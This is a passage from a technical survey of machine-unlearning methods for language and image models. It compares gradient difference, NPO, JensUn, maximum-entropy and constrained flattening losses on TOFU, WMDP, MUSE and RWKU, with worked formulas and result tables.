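The paper's own method, SAGO, combines the gradients one weight at a time. It uses the forget gradient where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient where they have opposite signs. Suppose a model has two weights, with a retain gradient of (3, 1) and a forget gradient of (−1, 2). Plain gradient difference adds them to get (2, 3), PCGrad gives (2.3, 3.1) and SAGO gives (3, 2). The cosine similarities between these combined gradients and the retain gradient are 0.79, 0.82 and 0.96, respectively.

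The measurements on Zephyr-7B follow the same order. Accuracies are percentages of questions answered correctly on the cybersecurity part of WMDP (a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge) and on MMLU. Each question in both tests has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Cosine of the step with the forget gradient | Cosine with the retain gradient |
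|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 | 59.8 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 55.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | 27.0 | 58.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | 26.2 | 59.7 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

SAGO follows the forget gradient much less closely, yet accuracy on the hazardous questions still falls almost to chance. Much of the original forget gradient was apparently unnecessary for this drop. The difference between the two methods is far larger on the biosecurity questions, where gradient difference reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.1 per cent, no better than guessing, while SAGO kept it at 54.1 per cent.

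The remedy protects knowledge close to the target less well. Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to forget 50 famous people from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, and measured how well its answers about related subjects overlapped with the correct ones. The original model scored 85.1, compared with 15.5 after gradient difference and 32.1 after SAGO. The best combination, SAGO with a bounded forget loss, reached only 56.9.

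Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, start from a condition for doing no harm. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx \nabla L_r\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is zero for every retain example exactly when $\Delta\theta$ is perpendicular to all of their gradients. The method therefore collects gradients from a small batch of retain examples and removes the component of the forget step that lies in their span. It measures angles using the optimiser's scaling of its steps. Unlike PCGrad, it projects whether or not the gradients conflict. The guarantee holds only for the sampled examples and for small steps. Each step leaves an error proportional to the square of the step size, and these errors can build up over a long run.

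On TOFU, Zhou and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from a short opening. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, adding the projection to gradient difference raised extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.29 to 0.46, with no loss of forgetting. The original model scored 0.92, so about half of what it had memorised about those authors could still not be extracted. The projection did not help on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting the Harry Potter novels, where the model had collapsed completely. Its answers to the retain questions had no overlap with the correct ones, with or without the projection.

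*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps both losses unchanged but changes how the optimiser turns a gradient into a step. AdamW, the usual optimiser, handles each weight separately. Without its running averages, it would move every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. But the weights of a transformer form matrices, and each matrix acts on a whole vector of activations. A spectral update takes the singular value decomposition of a matrix's gradient, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and steps along $UV^\top$. This keeps the gradient's directions but gives them all equal size. It is the steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by the most it can stretch any input vector.

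Choi and colleagues combine memorisation, privacy and utility on TOFU into one score. The retrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model scores 0.74. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, gradient difference rose from 0.38 under AdamW to 0.61 under SOAP, the best of three approximations to the spectral update. Negative preference optimisation, a bounded relative of gradient ascent, rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. On RWKU, the spectral version of gradient difference retained more related knowledge (65 against 57 per cent) but left slightly more of the target knowledge (15 against 11 per cent).

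These improvements are hard to compare because the baseline results differ. All three groups ran gradient difference on Zephyr-7B with WMDP. For cybersecurity, Xiao and colleagues report an MMLU accuracy of 55.6 per cent after forgetting, and Zhou and colleagues report 47.7, although forgetting was about equally complete in both. For biosecurity, an accuracy of 25.1 per cent compares with 45.3 for Choi and colleagues, whose model had forgotten only slightly less. Differences in tuning between groups thus affect the results more than most of the improvements any one group reports.

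### Negative preference optimisation

Changing the direction of the step leaves gradient ascent without a floor. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. It raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, both relative to the original model. A forget example resembles a pair with only the worse answer, so they dropped the term for the better one:

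$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{b}\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of the forget answer, $p_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $b$ is a positive constant. The loss falls towards zero as $p$ does but can never go below it. Differentiating with respect to $\ln p$, which is the quantity that gradient ascent lowers directly, gives

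$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \ln p} = \frac{2p^{b}}{p^{b}+p_0^{b}}$$

The NPO gradient for an example is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient times this weight. The weight is 1 at the start, when $p = p_0$, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. In the limit as $b$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the founding-date example, where $p_0$ is 0.90, the weight when $p$ has fallen to 0.01 is about 0.78 for $b = 0.1$ and 0.02 for $b = 1$.

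Klochkov proposes another bounded loss, −ln(1 − p), which doesn't need the original model as a reference. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the push on the true answer's logit is −p. This push is strongest at the start, when gradient ascent and NPO are both slow.

| Forget loss | Push at p = 0.90 | Push at p = 0.50 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
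| NPO, b = 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.49 | −0.77 |
| NPO, b = 1 | −0.10 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| −ln(1 − p) | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.01 |

With $b = 0.1$, NPO behaves almost the same as gradient ascent here, but the example has a one-word answer. For longer text, NPO computes its weight from the probability of the whole sequence, as Klochkov notes. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and the probability of each falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. The passage becomes about 130,000 times less likely. The weight is then 0.47 for $b = 0.1$ and practically zero for $b = 1$, so with $b = 1$ the forgetting would stop almost as soon as it began.

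Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about the speed of collapse in two-class logistic regression with nearly perpendicular inputs and no more forget examples than input dimensions. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance also keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once $p$ is small, the NPO weight is roughly $2(p/p_0)^b$, so each drop in probability slows the next one.

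The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the language-model experiments use AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. If the weights of all forget examples shrank together and there were no retain loss, AdamW would undo much of the slowdown. In practice the weights shrink at different times, so NPO's updates come to depend less on examples the model has already forgotten, and more on the retain loss and the examples it has not yet forgotten.

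In a synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples from two distributions. They measured the KL divergence from the retrained model to the unlearned one on each set. On the forget set, gradient ascent and NPO both reached a divergence below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, the divergence kept growing under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss, but rose slowly and levelled off under NPO with a retain loss.

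On TOFU the difference was large by the standards of 2024. With 5 per cent of the authors to forget, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. With 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. After tuning the weight of the retain loss, Zhang and colleagues also passed this threshold when forgetting 50 and 90 per cent of the authors. They plotted each method at its best epoch, which if anything favours methods that later collapse, such as gradient ascent.

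They also found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility. They attribute this to the retain loss preserving the phrasing of answers while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then writes fluent sentences with the wrong details, as the retrained model does for authors who were not in its training data.

Later comparisons are less favourable to NPO. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on historical facts, NPO left a win rate of 0.27 against the original model, hardly better than gradient difference's 0.22. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) found NPO and gradient ascent almost indistinguishable after 500 steps on TOFU, with average forget losses of 1.561 and 1.560 nats per token, up from 1.004. The two methods start with identical gradients and, for a small $b$, diverge only after the probabilities have fallen far, so NPO's advantage is greatest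 in long or aggressive runs.

Yao instead chooses a stopping point in advance. H2DF sets a target range based on the original model's loss on comparable text outside the forget set. If an example's loss is below the range, H2DF pushes it up much as gradient ascent does. The push fades inside the range, and an optional second term lowers the loss of examples that overshoot. Over three runs on TOFU, H2DF's forget loss averaged 1.53 with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 1.60 and 0.20 for gradient ascent. Gradient difference did about as well but needed retain data at every step, while H2DF needed it only every tenth step.

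### A refusal with a bounded loss

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, gives the model something to say. The target for every forget question is the phrase "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the original answer. The obvious way to teach it would be the KL divergence from target to output, which for a single target token is −ln q, where q is the token's current probability. This loss has a floor at zero, so it does not run away as gradient ascent does. It has no ceiling, however, and the original model gives "No idea" almost no probability. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average:

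$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Singh and colleagues calculate the initial gradient of each loss with respect to the logits and sum the absolute values of its entries. The sum is $2(1-q)$ for the KL divergence and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where $q$ is the probability of the refusal token. When $q$ is 0.001, the sums are about 2.0 and 0.007.

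JensUn's retain loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and original outputs on retain questions, so its gradient is exactly zero before training begins. This makes the forget loss's weak start an advantage, because a KL forget loss makes large changes before the retain loss can oppose them. Singh and colleagues found that the quality of the model's answers dropped early under the KL loss and never recovered. With the Jensen–Shannon forget loss, the forget and retain gradients stayed about equal in size and quality held steady.

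To test the method, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 forget and 500 retain questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both alone and after three answered retain questions. This is a much stricter test than asking once, and it raised the measured accuracy of some unlearned models by as much as 43 percentage points. Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with accuracies in per cent, were:

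| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 46.8 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| KL divergence | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

JensUn forgot completely on this test with the smallest loss in answer quality. Its refusals rarely spread to related retain questions, where 4.2 per cent of 4,000 answers were refusals or otherwise broken. Forgetting whole people from RWKU was harder. With ten people to forget, a different model, Phi-3 Mini, still answered 6.1 per cent of the direct questions and 16.3 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank ones. Its accuracy on retain questions fell from about 60 to about 42 per cent.

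Answering "No idea" is more honest to a user than making up a date, but if a model refuses only one set of questions, an observer can tell which facts somebody wanted to hide.

### What a bound leaves in the weights

A bound limits how far training changes the outputs, but the loss still depends only on the outputs. For example, NPO's weight shrinks when the answer becomes unlikely, whether the model no longer encodes the fact or still encodes it but rarely outputs it.

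In Klochkov's experiments on MUSE-News, where Llama-2-7B must forget a collection of BBC articles, NPO and gradient ascent suppressed the articles' wording, but most of the facts could still be retrieved through questions. NPO reduced the score for word-for-word reproduction from 56.3 to zero, far below the retrained model's 21.8. The score for answering questions about the articles fell only from 64.2 to 51.1, whereas the retrained model scored 33.1. Gradient ascent gave nearly identical figures.

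Klochkov then trained a model with the −ln(1 − p) loss and a penalty for moving too fast from a slowly updated copy of itself. This lowered the question score to 40.2, but MMLU accuracy also fell, which suggested that the model had become worse at answering questions of any kind. Further training on general instructions, which were unlikely to contain the news articles, restored MMLU accuracy and raised the question score to 58.1, so the facts had still been in the weights.

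JensUn held up much better under a similar test. Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models further on either unrelated data or the retain questions. In models that had first undergone 400 steps of unlearning, this raised JensUn's accuracy on the forgotten facts from 1 to 3 per cent in both cases, while accuracy with gradient difference recovered to about half. In a harder test, they retrained a JensUn model on the forget questions for two of the five topics. It then answered 5 per cent of the questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000.

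The bound probably contributes to this durability indirectly, by allowing longer training. After 200 steps of unlearning, a model trained with JensUn recovered to 23 per cent when retrained on the retain questions. Doubling the steps prevented most of that recovery and left the win rate at 0.53, whereas more steps of gradient difference made the model less fluent and the unlearning no harder to reverse. But Singh and colleagues tested only the model's answers and had no comparison model that had never learned these facts, so the extra steps may have either erased the facts or made the refusal harder to undo.

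## Training towards a uniform output

JensUn trains a model to give one chosen reply in place of the forgotten answer. Training towards a uniform target instead teaches the model to give every class or token the same probability, which maximises entropy. The reasoning behind the uniform target is that a model that knows nothing about a question should have no preference among the possible answers.

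Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, built a loss for language models on this idea. Their picture of ignorance is a network with random weights, which has seen no data and guesses every token blindly. For a forget text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,u) = \ln K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

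Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution for token $t$, and $u$ gives every token a probability of $1/K$. The second form follows because each divergence is the sum of $p_i\ln(p_iK)$, which equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the entropy. Entropy lies between zero and $\ln K$, so the loss does too. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is 10.4 nats. Yuan and colleagues multiply this loss by a constant and add ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set. Neither term can be negative, so the total is bounded below, unlike the gradient difference loss.

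The sum covers the tokens of both the question and the answer, whereas most earlier methods compute the forget loss only on the answer. When Yuan and colleagues left the questions out, performance on the retain set became less stable.

### Two ways to flatten an output

A model can also learn a uniform label by ordinary cross-entropy, which amounts to minimising the divergence in the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. On the World Health Organization question, the first push on the four logits is then target minus probability, or (−0.65, +0.19, +0.22, +0.24). Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ instead pushes logit $i$ by

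$$-p_i\,\big(\ln p_i + H(p)\big)$$

which gives about (−0.28, +0.14, +0.09, +0.04).

Both losses lower the logit for 1948, but the uniform label raises 1946 fastest and the entropy loss raises 1949 fastest. The uniform label weights all four answers equally, so an answer with almost no probability adds a large term to the loss. The entropy loss weights each answer by the model's own probability, so it mostly lowers the highest probability. The difference matters more in a real vocabulary, where tens of thousands of tokens have probabilities near zero and the uniform label pushes all of them up.

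The entropy loss also starts with a weaker push than the uniform-label loss. If 1948 had a probability of 0.999 and the other years shared the rest, the push on its logit would be −0.75 with a uniform label, −0.008 with the entropy loss and −0.001 with gradient ascent. Unlike the push from gradient ascent, the pushes from both flattening losses fade as the output approaches the uniform distribution, and near it they are almost identical.

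Neither loss uses the fact that 1948 is correct. If the logits could move freely, they would converge without changing order, and 1948 would remain the most likely answer until all four were equally likely. Incomplete flattening can therefore leave the correct answer as the most likely, whereas training on random wrong labels makes it the least likely. In a real network, the shared weights disturb the order, and when thousands of tokens are nearly level, tiny differences determine the output. One of Yuan and colleagues' models produced a single Cyrillic letter repeated hundreds of times when asked for the book titles of an invented novelist it had forgotten, while a network with random weights repeated the Portuguese word "depois".

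### Forgetting twenty real people

On TOFU, entropy training gave the best balance of any method that Yuan and colleagues compared. They also ran a harder test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using real people it had learned about in pretraining. They chose 20 people to forget and used the model's own answers to 20 questions about each as the forget set. They used another 20 people for the retain set and 20 more to measure how much the model retained about others.

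Utility in the table below combines six measures on that last group, including word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, and logical agreement between that answer and the model's text. The forgetting score is one minus the average of five such measures on the forget set. TriviaQA tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems, and both scores are percentages.

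| Method | Utility | Forgetting | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 27.1 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| Refusal with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Maximum entropy with retain loss | 0.49 | 0.93 | 48.5 | 69.5 |

Answer preservation, also from Yuan and colleagues, is a retain loss that lowers the probability of a refusal on retain questions while maintaining the probability of the original answer. The difference is clearest in the TriviaQA column. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA's short questions and answers resemble the forget set so closely that most methods damage both.

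The forgetting score overstates the gap between entropy training and NPO. Only 7 per cent of the NPO model's answers about the forgotten people implied the correct one. The model scored badly mainly because it still wrote relevant sentences, which share words with the right answer even when the facts are wrong. Random characters share no words with the right answer, so they score better than a fluent but incorrect sentence.

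Some of the damage from gradient difference also came from changing every weight. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that are the only weights trained. Utility under gradient difference rose to 0.41, compared with 0.46 for entropy training. Training on the retain set alone, with no forget loss, gave 0.48, so the entropy loss itself lowered utility only slightly. Gradient difference still did far worse on TriviaQA, at 11.5 per cent against 43.6.

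### One request after another

Requests to forget rarely arrive all at once. Yuan and colleagues simulated successive requests on TOFU in three separate sequences, with ten requests covering 1 per cent of the authors each, ten covering 5 per cent and nine covering 10 per cent. They applied each request to the model left by the previous one, and the retain set shrank with each request.

With the smallest requests, gradient difference and NPO both lost nearly all their utility at some point in the series. Entropy training kept its utility high throughout, including with the larger requests. The utility of refusal with answer preservation held up until the last few requests of 10 per cent, then fell almost to zero once 90 per cent of the authors had been removed. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set prevented most of that fall, so a shortage of retain data probably caused it.

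NPO's failure over a series of requests is surprising, because it can forget 5 or 10 per cent of the authors in a single request. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference model. NPO reduces the weight on its forgetting update as an answer becomes less likely than under the reference. In a series, the reference is the model from the previous request, so the weight returns to 1 at the start of each request, even if earlier requests have already made the answers less likely. Keeping the first model as the reference stabilised NPO, but it requires the developer to store a model that still contains everything people asked to have deleted. A uniform target stays the same across requests and doesn't require a stored model.

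### A hard limit on the damage

The entropy loss still leaves a developer to choose how much weight the retain loss gets. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, replace this choice with a limit. Their method, PDU, minimises the forget loss on condition that the retain loss stays below a budget $B$, set slightly above the original model's retain loss. The weight $\lambda$ then adjusts itself after each step:

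$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(L_r - B)\big)$$

Here $L_r$ is the retain loss and $\eta$ is a step size. While the retain loss is within budget, $\lambda$ shrinks and training prioritises forgetting. When the loss exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ grows until training brings the loss back down. The theory guarantees an optimal solution only if both losses are convex functions of the model, and this condition fails when the model is a neural network with a fixed set of weights.

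PDU also flattens the logits directly. For each token of the answer, its forget loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the average of all $K$ logits:

$$\Big(\max_i z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} z_i\Big)^2$$

The founding-date logits of 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 average 1.85, so the gap between the top logit and the average is 2.65 and the loss is 7.03. The push is (−3.98, +1.33, +1.33, +1.33), which lowers the top answer's logit and raises the others equally. The loss reaches zero only when all the logits are equal.

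Entesari and colleagues prove that a gap of at most $\delta$ limits the largest probability to

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\delta K/(K-1)}}$$

In the example, this limit is 0.92, just above the actual value of 0.90. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 10 would still limit the top token's probability to about 15 per cent.

They argue that the gradient of an entropy loss vanishes as the output becomes uniform while PDU's does not, but both vanish at the uniform distribution. Close to it, the gradient from a uniform label on the top logit is roughly the gap divided by the vocabulary size, while the gradient from PDU is twice the gap. With 128,000 tokens, PDU's gradient is about 256,000 times as large, although an optimiser that rescales its steps would remove much of the difference.

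Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on forgetting 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. With Llama-3.2-3B it scored 0.68 for utility and 0.91 for forgetting, compared with 0.51 and 0.68 for NPO and 0.53 and 0.58 for gradient difference. The retrained model, the standard PDU was meant to approach, scored 0.65 and 0.69, so PDU went well past it on forgetting. Fluency, which a language model rated out of ten, fell from 9.8 to 7.8, a drop they attribute to incoherent answers on the forget set. The limit gave less protection on MUSE-News, where Llama-2-7B's score for questions about retained articles fell from 0.56 to 0.40, below the 0.48 that gradient difference kept. Entesari and colleagues did not test whether further training or jailbreaks bring the forgotten material back.

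Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, object that an ordinary entropy loss keeps changing the model after a token is already uncertain enough. Their loss for each token is

$$\max\big(0,\ \tau\ln K - H(p)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches that fraction of its maximum, the gradient is exactly zero. BLADE also takes several steps on the retain set before each forgetting step, and lets the weight of the retain loss rise quickly but fall slowly. In a series of four requests on MUSE-News it stayed stable, while the strongest competing method collapsed.

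A model can still give the right answer when its output has high entropy, though. With 128,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.8$, the loss would be satisfied if the correct token had a probability of about 0.25 and the others shared the rest evenly. A model that always outputs its most likely token would then give the correct one.

### Flattening fewer things

Training a model towards a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary removes more than knowledge of a fact. After the words "The World Health Organization was founded in", somebody who doesn't know the date still expects a year, but a uniform distribution makes a comma or part of an unrelated word just as likely. Several later methods therefore flatten only part of the output.

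Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, flatten the model's probabilities only over the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Their method, DF-MCQ, has the model write 20 passages about a person and turns each passage into questions, 300 to 400 in all. It then trains the model to give every option letter the same probability. This target is the same whichever option is correct, so the method doesn't need an answer key. A retain loss preserves the model's original choices on questions about 100 celebrities.

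One test of DF-MCQ used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two little-known people to forget at a time. On five-option questions about them, accuracy fell from 74.3 to 18.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and the average entropy was 1.61 nats, equal to the maximum of ln 5. Although training only flattened the probabilities of the option letters, the model also refused 92.7 per cent of open questions, saying for example that it could find no information on the person. A model trained with a rival method, which uses passages about other people with the target's name put in, refused only 9.2 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly invented facts.

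Sun and colleagues regard the refusals as a sign of real removal, since a well-trained assistant refuses questions it can't answer. But they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the refusal rate partly reflects their tuning. Their yes-or-no questions are a better check, because they wrote them separately and forced an answer. The model answered yes to 78 per cent of true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58 and 75 per cent of false ones, depending on how the false statements were chosen. With only 23 true statements, that difference is too small to show that knowledge survived. The result doesn't rule out surviving knowledge either, because a last layer can produce equal scores from unchanged features.

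DF-MCQ can impair knowledge closely related to the target. Each person's Wikipedia page also mentions facts that the model should keep, such as where a town is. On multiple-choice questions about these facts, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 63.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues call the effect slight, but the rival method lost less than four percentage points. DF-MCQ showed no such loss on open questions, so the damage may be limited to the multiple-choice format used in training.

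*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) narrows the target in two other ways. Its method, PALU, uses a language model to find the sensitive phrases in each answer and changes only the first three tokens of each phrase, on the grounds that a model that starts a name wrongly will not finish it. At those positions, it flattens only the logits of the 5,000 tokens that were most likely under the original model. The loss is the average squared difference between these logits and a common value $c$. A KL term limits changes to the predictions for the ordinary words.

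Flattening one token instead of 5,000 reduced utility to about 0.0001. Flattening more than 5,000 hardly improved forgetting. Zhai and colleagues explain that when only one token is flattened, its probability moves to a near-synonym. They also found that a fully uniform distribution was too strict a target and distorted the model's natural outputs. The best choice for $c$ was the average of all the model's current logits.

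This version leaves the distribution uneven. Suppose PALU flattened only 1948 and 1949 in the founding-date example. Their logits would fall until they equalled the average of all four, at 0.55, while the other two stayed the same. The probabilities would then be 0.23, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.13, making 1947 the most probable date. PALU therefore combines flattening with suppression of the outputs that were previously most probable.

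Zhai and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, with 5 per cent of the authors to forget. A higher forget quality means that the unlearned model differed less from the retrained model on TOFU's test.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| PDU | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| PALU | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

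PDU does worse than NPO here, though Entesari and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and a larger forget set. On Llama-2-7B, PDU's forget quality was only 0.002 and its fluency 0.48. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also found PDU strong. With Llama-3.2-3B, it did slightly better than BLADE on two of three forget sets. As with gradient difference, tuning seems to matter as much as the method.

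### Uniform labels for images

The maximum-entropy baseline did worst of the four targets in the CovarNav comparison on CIFAR-10. It did so even though an image classifier doesn't have to produce grammatical text, which makes a uniform distribution over ten classes at least a conceivable output.

*WSS-CL* (Tran and Le, 2025) uses a uniform target only in its first stage. The second stage trains on the retained images and pushes the features of forgotten and retained images apart. When the forgotten images were a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the final network misclassified 25.1 per cent of them, close to the retrained model's 23.5 per cent, whereas SalUn misclassified 40.3 per cent. Since the final network classified about three quarters of the forgotten images correctly, it can't be giving uniform outputs for them. The second stage must have undone most of the flattening, so the first stage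 serves to disturb the network before the second repairs it.

Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *NOVO*, prepare for forgetting during the original training instead. Their vision transformer receives a learned key for each class. In every batch, they withhold the keys of randomly chosen classes and train the logits of those classes towards a common value. The developer can later make the model forget a class by removing its key, without further training. On CIFAR-100, removing a key reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, while accuracy on the other classes was 91.1 per cent.

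### Would an ignorant model answer uniformly?

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that uniform targets, refusals and suppression all make the mistake of having a researcher decide by hand what the output should look like. Their standard is the retrained model, so a uniform target is exactly right only if that model's output is uniform.

The gap between a uniform output and the retrained model's output depends on the rest of the training data. If the forget set is a single page and the retrained model still gives 1948 a probability near 0.90, a uniform output over the four years misplaces about 0.65 of the probability. Even if no page with the date remains, a uniform output over the whole vocabulary misplaces almost all of it.

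Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers that TOFU's retrained model gave about authors it had not been trained on. In 74 per cent of cases, the model gave a direct answer that contradicted the facts, such as a different profession for somebody's father. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on average, because a plausible biography shares many words with the true one. A language model that was never trained on the facts evidently tends to invent a confident answer rather than output random characters.

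Other evidence suggests that unlearning should at least raise the entropy of the output on forgotten data, which is a much weaker goal than making it uniform. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that a small network retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class gave higher-entropy outputs on that class than the original network did. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that, in language models, entropy separates memorised facts from fictitious ones more consistently than other measures of the output distribution. Its method therefore maximises entropy only on the tokens that carry the knowledge.

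Yuan and colleagues used the invented answers as an argument for entropy training. Somebody who asks a company to forget them does not want the model to make up a new biography. Other people may believe and spread the inventions, and the person may have to reveal the true facts to correct them. The person also cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from the forgetting or from the model's ordinary unreliability. Yuan and colleagues add that the retrained standard is unattainable for a real language model anyway, since nobody can find every relevant passage in the training data or predict what the retrained model would say.

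This is a good reason not to imitate a retrained model when the aim is to protect a person. It is a weaker reason to choose a uniform output, because a refusal also avoids the inventions and a user can understand it. The argument does not apply to untraining, where the retrained model's mistakes are part of the standard.

Cong and colleagues instead estimate what the forget set contributed to each logit and subtract it as the model answers. They train two small helper models. One learns the forget set and the retained material nearest to it, and the other learns only that nearby material. The method subtracts a multiple of the first helper's logits from the original model's and adds back a multiple of the second's. Each helper also learns to give uniform outputs on the data it should ignore, because adding or subtracting equal logits doesn't change the prediction. The method had the best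 overall score in five of six TOFU settings, but it leaves the original weights and all their knowledge intact.

Tests against a retrained model can also be misleading. Yuan and colleagues followed an entropy-trained model over five passes through the data as it was trained to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. After the first pass it still recited a sample answer word for word, and after each later pass it produced gibberish. Forget quality was 0.29 after the second pass, which counts as success, and below one in a trillion after all the others. The test measures only the probability the model assigns to correct answers relative to incorrect ones. That ratio fell during training and happened to pass the retrained model's value around the second pass.

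### Does flatness mark what was forgotten?

Uniform outputs hide the answer better than wrong labels do, but they can still reveal which topics the model was trained to forget. A user who asks about a novelist and gets a row of Cyrillic letters can guess that the novelist was one of them.

In image classifiers the sign is subtler. Chen and colleagues compared the entropy of outputs on forgotten images with that of a retrained model, which was also less confident than the original. Training on random labels raised the entropy well above the retrained model's, the same kind of sign that Golatkar and colleagues had found. Boundary shrink and boundary expanding kept it closer to the retrained model's.

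For language models, Zhai and colleagues ran membership attacks that compare the likelihood of the forgotten texts with that of texts the model never saw. A score below 0.5 means the forgotten texts tend to be less likely. On the simplest attack with Llama-3.1-8B, the retrained model scored 0.36 and PALU scored 0.14, so an attacker who knew the method could look for texts with unusually low likelihood. PDU scored 0.44 on that attack, closer to the retrained model, but it scored 0.91 against the retrained model's 0.49 on another attack that also accounts for how spread out each prediction is. NPO scored as low as PALU on the simplest attack with Llama-2-7B, so the problem is not unique to flattening.

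The kind of refusal DF-MCQ produces may be the least conspicuous result, depending on whom the model is trained to forget. One target was Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian, and few users would be surprised that a small model has no information about him. The same reply about a head of state would reveal the unlearning as clearly as gibberish would.

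## Pushing outputs away from those of the original model

Some methods reward outputs on the forget set that differ from the original model's. Unlike a uniform target, they don't specify what the new outputs should be. "Logit dissimilarity" describes this family of losses rather than one standard algorithm.

The losses differ in how they measure the difference. For a given input, let $z_o$ and $p_o$ be the original model's logits and probabilities, and $z$ and $p$ those of the model in training. Three natural measures are the KL divergence, the squared distance between logits, and one minus their cosine similarity:

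$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p),\qquad \lVert z-z_o\rVert^2,\qquad 1-\frac{z\cdot z_o}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_o\rVert}$$

Training raises the chosen measure on the forget set, usually with a retain loss that keeps other outputs in place.

### How SCRUB works

SCRUB, a method for image classifiers from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, uses the KL divergence. It keeps the original model frozen as a "teacher" and trains a copy, the "student", to match the teacher on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set:

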